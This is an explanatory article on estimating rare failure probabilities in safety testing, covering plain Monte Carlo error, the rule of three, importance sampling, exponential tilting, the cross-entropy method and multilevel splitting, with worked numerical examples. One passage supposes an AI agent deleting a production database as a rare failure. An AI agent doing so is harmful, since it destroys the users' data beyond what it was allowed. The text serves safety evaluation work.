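# Estimating rare failure probabilities by importance sampling, and how it differs from searching for the worst case

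## Why is random testing too slow for rare failures?

Rare-event estimation, a branch of statistics and engineering long used by banks and manufacturers, measures how often something very uncommon happens. In safety testing, that event is a failure, such as a car hitting a pedestrian, two aircraft passing too close to each other, or a language model giving a harmful answer. The obvious way to measure a failure rate is to run the system many times under ordinary conditions and count the failures. This works well for a rate of one in ten, but measuring a rate of one in a million takes more runs than most testers can afford.

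Two families of methods try to reduce the number of test runs needed. Importance sampling estimates the probability of failure by making failures more common in testing than in use, then weighting each test case to correct the count. Optimisation-based search looks for the worst case or the most probable failure. People easily confuse the two because both spend most of their runs near failures, but search alone does not estimate how often failures occur.

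### Notation and a small example

Write x for a test case, meaning everything that varies from one run to the next. In a rocket-landing test that Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, ran in simulation, x is a list of 100 numbers that describe the gusts of wind during the flight. Four more definitions complete the set-up:

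- The nominal distribution, P0, is the probability distribution of the conditions that the system should meet in use. For the rocket it describes which gusts are common and which are rare.
- The safety score, f(x), is a number for how safely the run went, where lower is worse. For the rocket it is minus the distance in metres between the touchdown point and the centre of the landing pad.
- The threshold, γ, marks where failure begins. With γ = −15, a landing 15 metres or more from the centre counts as a failure. All the test cases with f(x) ≤ γ together make up the failure region.
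- The failure probability is p = P0(f(X) ≤ γ), where the capital X stands for a test case drawn at random from P0. It is the share of the nominal distribution that lies in the failure region.

Sinha and colleagues assume that P0 is known, which is a large assumption because a different P0 gives a different p for the same system.

The same paper contains a toy problem, here called the two-corner example, that is simple enough to solve by hand. A test case consists of two numbers, x1 and x2, drawn independently from the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The safety score is f(x) = −min(|x1|, x2) and the threshold is γ = −3, so the system fails when |x1| ≥ 3 and x2 ≥ 3. On a graph, the failure region is two separate corners, at the upper right and upper left. Each corner is a failure mode, a distinct way of failing.

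The failure probability follows in two steps. Let Φ(−3) be the probability that a standard normal variable falls below −3, which is about 0.00135. The curve is symmetric, so x2 exceeds 3 with the same probability, while |x1| can exceed 3 on either side and does so with probability 2Φ(−3). The two variables are independent, so the probabilities multiply:

p = 2Φ(−3)² ≈ 3.6 × 10⁻⁶

That is one failure in about 274,000 runs, and each corner accounts for half of it.

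### Can it fail, where does it fail, how often does it fail?

Verification tries to prove that a system cannot fail, meaning that f(x) > γ for every x in some stated domain. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, explain that formal verification uses a mathematical model of the system's internals to find a failure if one exists, or prove that none does. It scales badly because it has to account for every possible execution. It can handle small neural networks, but networks with millions or billions of parameters are generally too large.

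A proof also covers only the conditions specified in it. Sinha and colleagues tested a neural-network controller for MountainCar, a standard exercise in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. Earlier researchers had formally verified this controller for a range of starting positions, but only with the car at rest. When Sinha and colleagues gave the car a small random starting velocity, which the proof didn't cover, the controller failed in about 1.6 runs out of 100,000.

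Falsification is a more modest task, which only requires finding one x with f(x) ≤ γ. The tester can treat the system as a black box, running it without looking inside. One counterexample proves that the system can fail. A search that finds none is much less conclusive because, as Corso and colleagues point out, proving the absence of failures this way could take a prohibitive or even infinite number of samples. They also define a more demanding version, most-likely failure analysis, in which the tester looks for the failure with the highest probability under the nominal distribution. In the two-corner example, (3, 3) and (−3, 3) tie for the most likely failure because they are the failures closest to the centre of that distribution.

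Estimation aims to find p itself, and verification, falsification and the most probable failure reveal little about it. If both variables in the two-corner example had a standard deviation of 1.5 instead of 1, the failure region would not change, and the most probable failures would still be (3, 3) and (−3, 3). A verifier would give the same result, and a falsifier could return the same counterexample. But p would be 2Φ(−2)², about one in a thousand, which is nearly 300 times its original value.

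Whether it is more useful to ask if a system can fail or how often it fails depends on the system. If a proof is feasible over the whole domain of use, it is better than any estimate. For a car in city traffic, Sinha and colleagues consider it trivial to show that failures exist, and they want to know the overall failure frequency and the relative likelihood of the different failure modes. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, similarly hold that finding a prompt that elicits a failure from a language model does not show how often the model produces that failure.

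### Why anyone cares about one in a million

One-in-a-million failures matter for language models because the models run so often. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers a million queries a day, each with a 10⁻⁶ chance of a harmful output. That model would produce an average of one harmful output a day, and if the queries are independent, about 63% of days would have at least one. Yang and colleagues consider rarer failures in agents, which are models that act on their own by running code or managing files. If more than a billion users were running agents at the same time, even a one-in-a-billion failure would happen repeatedly, and one such failure might be deleting a production database.

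Ordinary test sets are far too small to measure rare failure rates. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compares a system that is right 99.9% of the time with one that is right 99.999% of the time. Over a million queries, the first makes about 1,000 errors and the second about 10. But the first has a 37% chance of answering a thousand random questions without an error, in which case the test would not show that it is less reliable than the second.

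### The error of plain Monte Carlo

In plain Monte Carlo, we draw N test cases from P0, run them, and divide the number of failures by N. The result is an estimate of p that is right on average, though any single estimate can be off.

Score each run 1 if it fails and 0 if it does not. The score has mean p and variance p(1 − p). Averaging N independent scores leaves the mean alone and divides the variance by N, so the standard deviation of the estimate is √(p(1 − p)/N). What matters for a rare failure is the size of this error compared with p. An error of 0.001 is excellent when p is 0.3 and useless when p is 0.000001. Dividing by p gives the relative error:

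relative error = √((1 − p)/(pN))

For small p, the numerator is close to 1, so the relative error is about 1/√(pN). Accuracy therefore depends on the expected number of failures, pN, however many runs succeed. A relative error of 10% requires about 100 failures, and 1% requires about 10,000.

In the two-corner example, observing 100 failures at a rate of 3.6 per million takes about 27 million runs. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that when the failure probability p is about 10⁻ʳ, estimating it with an error of 10% takes 10ʳ⁺² samples. Kim and colleagues apply the same arithmetic to a language model with an error rate of 10⁻⁵ and get ten million queries. *SCARCE* (2026), a paper on rare failures of vision and language models, gives the same figure.

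For the two-corner example, 27 million runs take a few seconds of computing. But Sinha and colleagues also tested two programs that drive a simulated racing car, where one simulation could take up to a minute. At a minute each, 27 million simulations would take a single machine more than 50 years. They ran 2 million to get their reference values. The better of the two drivers failed at a rate of roughly 9.5 in a million, so 2 million runs should have produced only about 19 failures and a relative error above 20%. They acknowledge that the uncertainty in these reference values is not negligible.

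A smaller budget gives much worse estimates. Sinha and colleagues compared methods using 50,000 to 100,000 simulator runs per estimate, depending on the problem, and repeated each estimate ten times. Even 100,000 runs of the two-corner example yield only 0.36 failures on average, so about seven in ten estimates are exactly zero. The rest are far too high, because a single failure in 100,000 runs already implies a rate of ten in a million. Sinha and colleagues measured a relative mean-square error (the square of the relative error above) of 1.18 for plain Monte Carlo on this problem, which is worse than the error of 1 that would result from always estimating zero without running the simulator.

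Random testing still has advantages. The formula contains only p and N, so it does not depend on the number of variables in a test case, the shape of the failure region or the number of failure modes, all of which cause trouble for cleverer methods. The runs are also independent, so a tester can spread them over as many machines as are available. On the two-corner problem with looser thresholds, Sinha and colleagues found plain Monte Carlo more efficient once failures were more common than about one in a thousand, because the alternatives add overhead.

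The difficulty comes from the p under the square root. If engineers make a system ten times safer, they need ten times as many runs to measure the new failure rate with the same relative accuracy.

### What a clean record is worth

Testers of reliable systems often see no failures, and the usual margin of error is then no help. Rubino and Tuffin (2009), in *Monte Carlo & Rare Events*, give the standard confidence interval as the sample mean plus or minus a multiple of σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of a single run's score and n is the number of runs. If no run fails, every score is zero, so the estimate of σ is also zero. The interval then shrinks to a single point at zero, and it seems certain that the system never fails.

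A better approach is to ask how large p could be before a clean record became surprising. The probability of N runs without a failure is (1 − p)^N. Set this equal to 0.05 and take logarithms:

N · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p, so p ≈ 3/N. This is the rule of three: after N random runs without a failure, 3/N is an upper limit on p with 95% confidence.

The rule is well known in medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons when some were claiming zero deaths, or even zero complications, in their series of operations. A surgeon with no deaths in 300 operations can rule out only death rates above roughly 1%.

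The limit is easy to misread as an estimate. After 100,000 runs of the two-corner example without a failure, it is 30 in a million, about eight times the true value. The same problem arises in drug regulation. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes guidance for companies to use the rule to assign a frequency to a side effect that never appeared in their trials, and warns that this makes some side effects look more frequent than they are.

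The rule also gives the number of runs needed to support a safety claim. To claim with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a million runs, a tester needs three million random runs without a failure. Even a system whose true failure rate is half that limit has only about a 22% chance of completing three million runs without a failure.

| Failure probability p | Average runs per failure | Clean runs needed to bound the rate at p | Runs needed for 10% relative error |
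|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 300,000 | 10 million |
| 3.6 in a million (two-corner example) | 274,000 | 820,000 | 27 million |
| 1 in a million | 1 million | 3 million | 100 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 billion | 3 billion | 100 billion |

A tester can do little to change p, which depends on the system and its conditions of use, or N, which the budget fixes. But all of these figures are for test cases drawn from P0. A tester can instead draw them from another distribution in which failures are common, as long as they can then calculate how much weight to give each failure.

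## How does importance sampling work, and which samples are informative?

Kahn and Mann (1957) illustrate importance sampling in *Monte Carlo*, a RAND paper, by estimating the probability that two dice total three. Only two of the 36 equally likely throws do (a one then a two, or a two then a one), so the answer is 1/18. Plain Monte Carlo means throwing fair dice and counting how often the total is three. Kahn and Mann load both dice so that a one and a two each come up with probability 1/3 rather than 1/6. A total of three then turns up in 2/9 of throws, four times as often as with fair dice, so they count each one as a quarter. The estimate is still right on average, and for the same number of throws its error is smaller by slightly more than a factor of two.

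Suppose the dice are now loaded more heavily, so that each shows only ones and twos, equally often. Half of all throws then add up to three, and each of those counts as 1/9. If the dice are instead thrown one at a time, and the second is loaded so that it always brings the total to three, every throw counts as 1/18 and a single throw gives the exact answer. But working out how to load the dice this way takes at least as much calculation as solving the original problem.

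### The identity

For test cases in general, write p0(x) for the probability of x under the nominal distribution P0, and q(x) for its probability under the proposal distribution, which is the one the tester actually draws from. (For continuous quantities such as gusts of wind, these are probability densities and the sums below become integrals.) Let I(x) be 1 if x is a failure, meaning f(x) ≤ γ, and 0 otherwise. The failure probability is the total nominal probability of the failures:

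p = Σ p0(x) · I(x)

Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) changes nothing:

p = Σ q(x) · [p0(x)/q(x)] · I(x)

The right-hand side is now an average over draws from q. The ratio in square brackets is the importance weight, w(x) = p0(x)/q(x), which was a quarter for the first pair of loaded dice. To use the identity, the tester draws N test cases from q, runs the system on each, scores every failure with its weight and every success with zero, and averages the scores:

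estimate of p = (1/N) Σ w(xᵢ) · I(xᵢ)

Each score has mean p when x comes from q, so the average also has mean p for any N, which makes it an unbiased estimate. Angell and colleagues use the same identity for language models, where x is a whole answer and a second model classifies it as harmful or not.

Importance sampling divides by q(x), so the proposal must give nonzero probability to every failure that has nonzero probability under P0. This requirement is called the support condition. Suppose someone loads the dice so that the first always shows a one and the second always shows a two. Every throw totals three and has weight 1/36, so the estimate is 1/36 with no visible error. The estimate stays at half the true value however many throws are made, because the dice never show a two followed by a one.

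The proposal q can leave out successes because they add nothing to the estimate of the failure probability. Angell and colleagues nevertheless ask for q(x) > 0 wherever the nominal probability is positive. In the lecture slides *Monte Carlo*, Owen (2018) calls this condition a "safe harbour" because it works for any quantity the tester wants to estimate.

The tester also needs to calculate the weight, which requires knowing both probabilities. If they are known only up to a constant factor, the tester can use self-normalised importance sampling, which divides the weighted count of failures by the sum of the weights of all the draws, so that the unknown constants cancel. This variant needs a proposal that covers the successes too, and it loses some accuracy. Owen points out that even with the best proposal, half the draws are successes and the variance can't approach zero. For a rare failure,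 the relative error with N draws is at least about 2/√N, so an accuracy of 10% takes 400 draws or more.

### Origins in radiation shielding

The method grew out of a problem in nuclear physics, calculating how much radiation gets through a thick shield. Kahn (1948), in *Particle histories for plane slabs*, described early work on solving this problem by sampling. Andral (2022), in *An attempt to trace the birth of importance sampling*, traces the idea to two papers of June 1949, one by Herman Kahn and one by Gerald Goertzel, who was working on the same problem. Kahn's 1949 paper already contains the identity above. Both men first called the technique "quota sampling", a name statisticians were using for something else. By 1950 both had switched to "importance sampling" at Goertzel's suggestion.

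Statisticians may have been the first to use importance sampling. Andral quotes a 1950 footnote by the mathematician J. H. Curtiss, who had heard from W. Edwards Deming, a specialist in survey sampling, that samplers in the social sciences had known the method for years in various forms, sometimes as "sampling with probability in proportion to size". *Methods of Reducing Sample Size in Monte Carlo Computations* (Kahn and Marshall, 1953) later treated Monte Carlo calculation as a problem in mathematical statistics, and included importance sampling among the ways to get the same accuracy from fewer samples.

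The shielding problem shows what the physicists meant by importance. A particle enters the shield, collides with atoms, and then bounces back, is absorbed, or comes out the far side. A simulation of a thick shield that uses the real probabilities spends nearly all its time on particles that never get through. Kahn and Mann recommend simulating some events more often than they really occur: collisions that send the particle forward, collisions that cost it little energy, and long forward jumps. The weights then correct the count. In a 1950 paper that Andral quotes, Kahn defines a region's importance as proportional to how much it contributes to the answer, and says that samples should fall in each region in proportion to its importance times the probability of reaching it.

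Which samples are important depends on what the tester wants to know. Kahn and Mann warn that simulated particles chosen to measure penetration give a very poor estimate of how much radiation bounces back. In their similar example from weapons research, simulating missiles that are more accurate than the real ones produces more hits. This helps in estimating the chance of destroying an airfield, but loses information about light damage and where the misses land.

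### The proposal with zero variance

The last pair of loaded dice has a counterpart for any system. Take the nominal distribution, remove all the successes, and scale up what remains so that it adds up to 1:

q*(x) = p0(x) · I(x)/p

Every draw from q* is a failure, and its weight is p0(x)/q*(x) = p. Every score therefore equals p, so the variance is zero and one draw gives p exactly.

The formula for q* contains p, the number the tester is trying to find. The tester can draw from q* without knowing p by drawing from P0, running the system and discarding the successes. But this takes an average of 1/p runs per failure, the large number of runs that importance sampling was supposed to avoid, and the tester still can't calculate the weight.

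In practice q* serves as a target. *Optimality in importance sampling* (Llorente and Martino, 2025) describes the usual approach. The tester picks a family of distributions with adjustable parameters, choosing one where they can draw samples from any member and calculate its probability at any point. They then look for the member closest to q* by some measure of the difference between distributions.

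### Scarcity and dispersion

How much does it cost to miss the target? Yang and colleagues, whose work on language models comes up in a later section, give an exact answer that separates two causes of error. It takes two quantities. Let r be the probability that a draw from the proposal is a failure. Let q_F be the proposal restricted to failures, in the same way that q* is the nominal distribution restricted to failures. The mismatch between them is

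D = average of (q*(x)/q_F(x) − 1)² over draws from q_F

This is the chi-squared divergence, which Llorente and Martino say arises naturally from the theory of importance sampling. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and has no upper limit.

For a failing test case, p0(x) = p · q*(x) and q(x) = r · q_F(x), so its weight is (p/r) · q*(x)/q_F(x). The ratio q*/q_F has mean 1 over draws from q_F, so its mean square is 1 + D. Only a fraction r of draws fail, and the rest score zero, so the mean square of all the scores is r · (p/r)² · (1 + D), or p²(1 + D)/r. Subtracting the squared mean, p², gives the variance of one score. Dividing by p² and by N gives the square of the relative error:

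(relative error)² = (1/N) · [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

Yang and colleagues call (1 − r)/r event scarcity and D/r weight dispersion. Scarcity is large when the proposal seldom produces a failure. Dispersion is large when the proposal produces failures in the wrong proportions, sampling some parts of the failure region far too seldom for their nominal probability. In plain Monte Carlo, r = p and D = 0, so the formula reduces to the one in the previous section. D is also zero for all three of Kahn and Mann's loaded pairs, because each pair makes both ways of throwing three more common by the same factor. Only r changes, from 2/9 to 1/2 to 1.

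Scarcity is easy to deal with. Once half the draws are failures, the scarcity term equals 1, and on its own it would require only 100 draws for a relative error of 10%. If the other half were failures too, in the same proportions, the tester would save those 100 draws and halve the number required by dispersion. But D can grow without limit, so a tester who already sees plenty of failures can need far more extra draws if the proportions are wrong than they could save by producing more failures.

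Under this formula, the most informative samples come from the part of the failure region with the most nominal probability. A draw there accounts for a large share of p, and a proposal that rarely samples there gives more dispersed estimates. The severity of a failure does not matter, because the formula depends only on whether the safety score f(x) is below the threshold. A rocket that lands 16 metres from the centre of the pad and one that lands 500 metres away each count as one failure. If the 16-metre misses are thousands of times more common, nearly all of p comes from them.

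If a tester cares about severity, p is the wrong quantity to estimate, and they could estimate the average damage per flight instead. Owen's more general result is that the best proposal for such an average is proportional to the size of the quantity times its nominal probability. That proposal would draw the 500-metre misses more often, but how often would still depend on their nominal probability.

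### A worked example: exceeding 4

Let x be a standard normal variable, with safety score f(x) = −x and threshold γ = −4, so the system fails when x is 4 or more. The failure probability is p = Φ(−4) ≈ 3.17 × 10⁻⁵. Plain Monte Carlo needs 100/p draws, or about 3.2 million, to estimate p with a relative error of 10%.

As a proposal, take a normal distribution with the same standard deviation and its centre moved from 0 to θ. The weight is the ratio of the two bell curves:

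w(x) = exp(−x²/2)/exp(−(x − θ)²/2) = exp(−θx + θ²/2)

To find the error, we need the mean square of the scores under q. It equals the mean of w(x) · I(x) under P0, because one of the two factors of w turns q back into p0. Completing the square in the exponent then gives

mean square of the scores = exp(θ²) · Φ(−(4 + θ))

Dividing this by p² and subtracting 1 gives the sum of scarcity and dispersion. The number of draws needed for a relative error of 10% is 100 times that sum.

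With θ = 4, the mean square is e¹⁶ · Φ(−8) ≈ 5.53 × 10⁻⁹. Its ratio to p² ≈ 1.003 × 10⁻⁹ is 5.51, so the tester needs about 450 draws. With θ = 8, the mean square is e⁶⁴ · Φ(−12) ≈ 1.11 × 10⁻⁵ and the ratio is about 11,000, so the tester needs 1.1 million draws, even though about 99.997% of them are failures.

| Centre of the proposal, θ | Draws that fail | Scarcity | Dispersion | Draws for 10% relative error |
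|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain Monte Carlo) | 0.003% | 31,600 | 0 | 3.2 million |
| 2 | 2.3% | 43 | 9.7 | 5,300 |
| 4 | 50% | 1 | 3.5 | 450 |
| 6 | 97.7% | 0.02 | 32 | 3,200 |
| 8 | 99.997% | 0.00003 | 11,000 | 1.1 million |

About one in 44 draws from a proposal centred at 2 is a failure, but that proposal needs only about 1/200 as many draws as the one centred at 8. Moving the centre to 9 raises the number of draws needed to about 92 million, nearly 30 times as many as without importance sampling.

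Under the nominal distribution, about 89% of the failure probability lies between x = 4 and x = 4.5, and 99% between 4 and 5. A failure at x = 8 is more severe than one at x = 4, but about 26 billion times less likely. The proposal centred at 8 puts only one draw in 5,000 between 4 and 4.5. A typical draw, near 8, has a weight of about 10⁻¹⁴ and adds almost nothing to the estimate.

Suppose a tester takes 450 draws from this proposal, having heard that 450 is enough. There is about a 91% chance that no draw falls between 4 and 4.5, and the estimate is then usually far too low. If one draw lands just above 4, its weight is close to 1, and that draw alone makes the estimate up to 70 times too high. Unbiasedness means only that these errors average out over very many repetitions. Someone who sees a single result, with 450 failures in 450 runs, could easily mistake it for a very thorough test.

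If the threshold were 8 instead of 4, the failure probability would be about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶, and the same proposal, centred at 8, would estimate it to within 10% in about 930 draws.

A high failure rate does no harm if the failures come in the right proportions. Owen suggests a proposal that starts at the threshold and falls away exponentially, which here means 4 plus an exponential variable with mean 1/4. All of its draws are failures, as are nearly all draws from the proposal centred at 8, but its shape closely follows the tail of the bell curve. Its dispersion is about 0.01, and a single draw has a relative error of about 10%. The lecture notes *Importance sampling II* mention this option and a narrower bell curve, with a warning that the ratio of the densities can become large even where both are tiny. This happens if the narrower curve is centred at 4 and has a standard deviation below about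 0.71, because it then falls off so much faster than the nominal distribution that the weights grow without limit and the variance is infinite.

### Exponential tilting

Sliding a bell curve sideways is the simplest case of a general recipe called exponential tilting. The tester multiplies the nominal probability of each x by e^(θx), which favours large values when θ is positive, and divides by a constant so that the result adds up to 1:

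q(x) = p0(x) · e^(θx)/M(θ), where M(θ) is the average of e^(θX) under P0

The weight is then M(θ) · e^(−θx). For a standard normal variable, M(θ) = e^(θ²/2), and tilting by θ moves the centre to θ, which gives the weight in the example. According to the encyclopedia article *Exponential tilting*, the use of tilting in importance sampling is often attributed to David Siegmund, and its earliest formal version to Fredrik Esscher, after whom the technique is named in mathematical finance.

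For many common distributions, tilting changes a parameter but not the type of distribution. A tilted Poisson count is still Poisson, with a higher rate, and a tilted exponential waiting time is still exponential, with a longer mean. The tester can therefore draw from the proposal with the same software and calculate the weight from a short formula.

Tilting also limits the weights if all the failures lie on one side. When θ is positive, the weight shrinks as x increases, so a failure's weight is largest at the threshold. This maximum is e⁻⁸ (about 11 times p) for θ = 4 and 1 (about 32,000 times p) for θ = 8. The limit no longer holds if there are also failures on the other side. In the two-corner example, tilting towards the right-hand corner would make failures in the left-hand corner even rarer, and the estimate would usually be about half of p.

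A common rule is to choose the tilt that puts the mean of the proposal at the edge of the failure region, which is θ = 4 in the example. The best value is about 4.12, but using it saves only four draws out of 450. The tester can also estimate the best tilt by sampling. Davies (2020), in *Part A Simulation*, takes a million draws from the proposal centred at 4 and uses them to estimate the mean square of the scores for other values of θ.

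With several variables, each can have its own tilt, and the hard part is deciding which ones not to tilt. Suppose the system in the example has a second normal input that doesn't affect whether it fails. Shifting that input by 1 multiplies the mean square of the scores by e, about 2.7, and raises the number of draws needed from 450 to 1,400. Shifting ten such inputs by 1 each multiplies the mean square by about 22,000. The tester would then need 12 million draws, more than with plain Monte Carlo, even though half of the draws would still be failures.

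Owen had this problem with a model of a software project. The project has ten tasks, some of which can't start until others have finished, and each takes a random, exponentially distributed time. The project takes about 18 days on average, and he wanted the probability that it takes more than 70. Since 70 is roughly four times the average, he first multiplied every task's mean time by four. Out of 10,000 draws, one had 43% of the total weight. The effective sample size (the number of equally weighted draws that would give the same precision) was 4.9. He then looked for a better factor for all ten tasks and found none that worked well.

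Lengthening only the four tasks on the critical path, again by a factor of four, did work. The critical path is the chain of tasks in which any delay holds up the whole project. With 200,000 draws, Owen estimated the probability at 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ with a relative error of about 1%. The variance was about 1,200 times smaller than that of plain Monte Carlo, which would have needed some 250 million runs to reach the same accuracy. Owen could pick out the four tasks because the project plan shows how the tasks depend on one another. A driving simulator comes with no such plan, so a tester has to find out from the runs which conditions to change and by how much.

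## How do adaptive methods find the failure region?

Adaptive methods use the test runs to find which conditions lead to failure. Sinha and colleagues describe this as "exploiting the most informative portions of random samples". The tester draws a batch of test cases from the nominal distribution, runs the system on all of them and ranks them by safety score. If failures are rare, the batch probably contains none, but some runs come closer to failing than others. The tester keeps the closest tenth, say, draws a new batch around them, and repeats the process until a good share of the draws are failures. In the early rounds, the near misses are useful only for showing which direction leads toward failure.

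So far this is just a search. To estimate the failure probability, the tester also has to track how far the sampling has moved from the nominal distribution. The cross-entropy method does this with importance weights, and multilevel splitting does it by recording the fraction of samples kept at each cut.

### The cross-entropy method

The operations researcher Reuven Rubinstein published an adaptive algorithm for rare events in 1997 and soon replaced its central step with a simpler one based on cross-entropy. *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method* (de Boer, Kroese and colleagues, 2005), which he co-wrote, explains the resulting method. It searches a chosen family of distributions for the proposal q closest to the ideal one, q*. It measures closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, also called cross-entropy, which is the average of ln(q*(x)/q(x)) over draws from q*.

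The main reason for using this measure is convenience. Minimising the variance directly usually takes a complicated numerical optimisation, while minimising the cross-entropy often comes down to taking an average. For a bell curve with a movable centre, the best centre is the average of the failures, counted in their nominal proportions. The algorithm approaches that average in stages:

1. Draw a batch from the current proposal, which in the first round is the nominal distribution. Run the system on each test case and sort the results by safety score.
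2. Set a temporary threshold that the worst 10% of the batch reach, or use the true threshold γ if the batch has already got that far. The test cases that reach it are the elite samples.
3. Give each elite sample its importance weight and refit the proposal to the weighted elite samples.
4. Repeat with the new proposal until the temporary threshold equals γ.
5. Draw a fresh batch from the final proposal and calculate the usual importance-sampling estimate.

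In the previous section's example, a standard normal variable fails by exceeding 4. If the batches are large enough to ignore random variation, the top 10% of draws in the first round lie above 1.28 and average 1.75, so the centre moves to 1.75. In the second round, the top 10% exceed 3.04, and their weighted average, 3.32, becomes the new centre. About a quarter of the draws in the third round are failures, so that round uses the true threshold and moves the centre to 4.23. This is nearly as good as the best possible centre, 4.12, and also needs about 450 draws for a relative error of 10%. Those 450 draws and the three rounds of 1,000 add up to about 3,450 runs, compared with 3.2 million for plain Monte Carlo.

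If the tester leaves out the weights and never stops at the true threshold, each round moves the centre by another 1.75, to about 8.8 after five rounds. A proposal centred there would need about 31 million draws, ten times as many as plain Monte Carlo. De Boer and colleagues use this unweighted version for optimisation, where the starting distribution is arbitrary and weighting by it would be meaningless. In many of their applications the samples eventually concentrate on a single point, which is what a search for the worst case needs. The same few lines of code can therefore estimate a probability or search for an extreme, depending mainly on whether step 3 includes the weights.

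De Boer and colleagues demonstrate the estimation version on a network of five links with random, exponentially distributed lengths. They estimate the probability that the shortest route from one end to the other is longer than 2. With 1,000 draws per round, the temporary threshold rose from 0.575 to 1.032, 1.502, 1.917 and finally 2. A last batch of 100,000 draws gave an estimate of 1.34 × 10⁻⁵ with a relative error of 3%. Plain Monte Carlo took 100 million draws to reach the same accuracy and gave an estimate of 1.30 × 10⁻⁵.

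The algorithm lengthened some links much more than others. The mean length of the first link rose from 0.25 to 1.69, while the mean length of the third rose only from 0.10 to 0.13. Owen had to study his project plan to decide which tasks to lengthen, but here the equivalent choice followed automatically from the weighted averages.

The result still depends on the family of proposals. In the two-corner example, the elite samples lie equally far to the left and the right, so their average x1 is zero. If the proposal is a single bell curve and only its centre can move, it never moves sideways, and the temporary threshold stalls at about −1.4, well short of −3. Refitting the spread as well lets the proposal reach both corners, but it would eventually shrink the standard deviation of x2 to about 0.27, far below 0.71, the point at which the variance of the estimate becomes infinite. Testers often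 use a mixture of several bell curves instead, because it can place one on each failure mode.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting uses the samples themselves to represent the distribution, so it doesn't require choosing a family of distributions. It dates to a 1951 paper by Herman Kahn and T. E. Harris on particle transmission. Siu-Kui Au and James Beck introduced a version to reliability engineering in 2001 as "subset simulation", and *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) treats that name and "adaptive multilevel splitting" as synonyms.

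The method breaks one small probability into several larger ones. Choose a series of levels L₁ > L₂ > … > L_K, ending at the failure threshold γ. A test case can only reach a level by passing all the earlier ones, so

p = P(f ≤ L₁) · P(f ≤ L₂ given f ≤ L₁) · … · P(f ≤ γ given f ≤ L_K₋₁)

If each factor is around 0.1, a modest number of samples is enough to estimate it. The difficulty is knowing where to put the levels. Cérou and Guyader (2007), in *Adaptive Particle Techniques and Rare Event Estimation*, point out that testers often don't know enough about the system to place them in advance, and propose setting them during the run. In the version with a fixed survival rate of 10%, the steps are:

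1. Draw N test cases from the nominal distribution, run them and sort them by safety score.
2. Put the first level at the score that the worst 10% reach. The first factor is 0.1.
3. Discard the other 90%, and copy the survivors at random until there are N test cases again.
4. Move each copy to a new position at random, without letting it go back above the level.
5. Sort the new population and repeat. When at least 10% of it has reached γ, the last factor is the fraction that fails. Multiply all the factors together.

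Step 4 is the hard part. The survivors follow the right distribution, the nominal one restricted to scores at or below the level. But copying leaves about ten of each, and ten identical test cases contain no more information than one. Step 4 has to spread the copies out without changing the distribution they follow.

### Moving the copies by Markov chain Monte Carlo

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) draws samples by a random walk in which each step depends only on the current position. The rules for accepting a step make the walk visit each region in proportion to its probability. In the common Metropolis–Hastings version, the tester makes a small random change to the current test case x, giving x′, and runs the system on x′. If x′ is above the level, the walk stays at x. Otherwise it moves to x′ with probability p0(x′)/p0(x), or always if x′ is the more probable of the two. (This simple ratio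 assumes that the random change is as likely to go from x′ to x as from x to x′.)

Suppose x is a standard normal variable, the current level requires x to be at least 2.5, and a copy is at 3.0. If the random change gives 2.4, the copy stays where it is. If it gives 3.2, the copy moves there with probability 0.54, because 3.2 has only 54% of the nominal probability density of 3.0. A copy at 3.2 always moves to 3.0 if the random change gives that value. So if the copies are in their nominal proportions, with 54 near 3.2 for every 100 near 3.0, equal numbers move in each direction and the proportions stay the same.

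The survivors are already in the region below the level, so the walk is needed only to make the copies different from one another, not to find that region. But every step requires another run of the system, even if it ends in a rejection.

### How many runs does splitting save?

If the failure probability is one in a million and the survival rate is 10%, splitting takes six levels, because 0.1⁶ = 10⁻⁶. In the ideal case, where the samples at each level are independent, each factor is an ordinary Monte Carlo estimate of a probability of 0.1. With N samples per level, its relative variance (the square of its relative error) is (1 − 0.1)/(0.1 · N), or 9/N. When independent estimates with small errors are multiplied, their relative variances approximately add, so the total is about 54/N. A relative error of 10% requires a total of 0.01, so N is about 5,400 samples per level, or 32,400 over all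 six levels. Plain Monte Carlo needs about 100 million samples for the same relative error.

The same calculation shows what happens with other survival rates:

| Survivors at each level | Levels | Samples per level | Samples in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 | 29,700 | 89,100 |
| 10% | 6 | 5,400 | 32,400 |
| 50% | 20 | 2,000 | 40,000 |

Keeping only a small fraction of the samples at each level makes each conditional probability hard to estimate, while keeping a large fraction requires many more levels. The total computation needed changes fairly little for fractions between 10% and 50%.

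The advantage over plain Monte Carlo grows as failures get rarer. For a failure probability of one in a billion, there are nine levels and the ideal total is 72,900 samples, a little more than double the total for one in a million. Plain Monte Carlo needs 100 billion runs, a thousand times as many as before.

These totals leave out the MCMC steps. With ten steps per copy, the one-in-a-million estimate takes about 275,000 runs, still a reduction of more than 300-fold. With 1,000 steps per copy, it takes 27 million, a reduction of less than fourfold. The practical benefit of splitting therefore depends heavily on how many steps the copies need to become nearly independent.

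Cérou and Guyader proved that, in the one-dimensional case and for large samples, choosing the levels during the run gives the same variance as fixing them beforehand. Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2015), in *Analysis of adaptive multilevel splitting algorithms in an idealized case*, showed that the estimate is unbiased however many samples the tester discards at each step. But their proof assumes that the replacements are exact independent draws, which a finite random walk can only approximate.

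### A test against formal proofs

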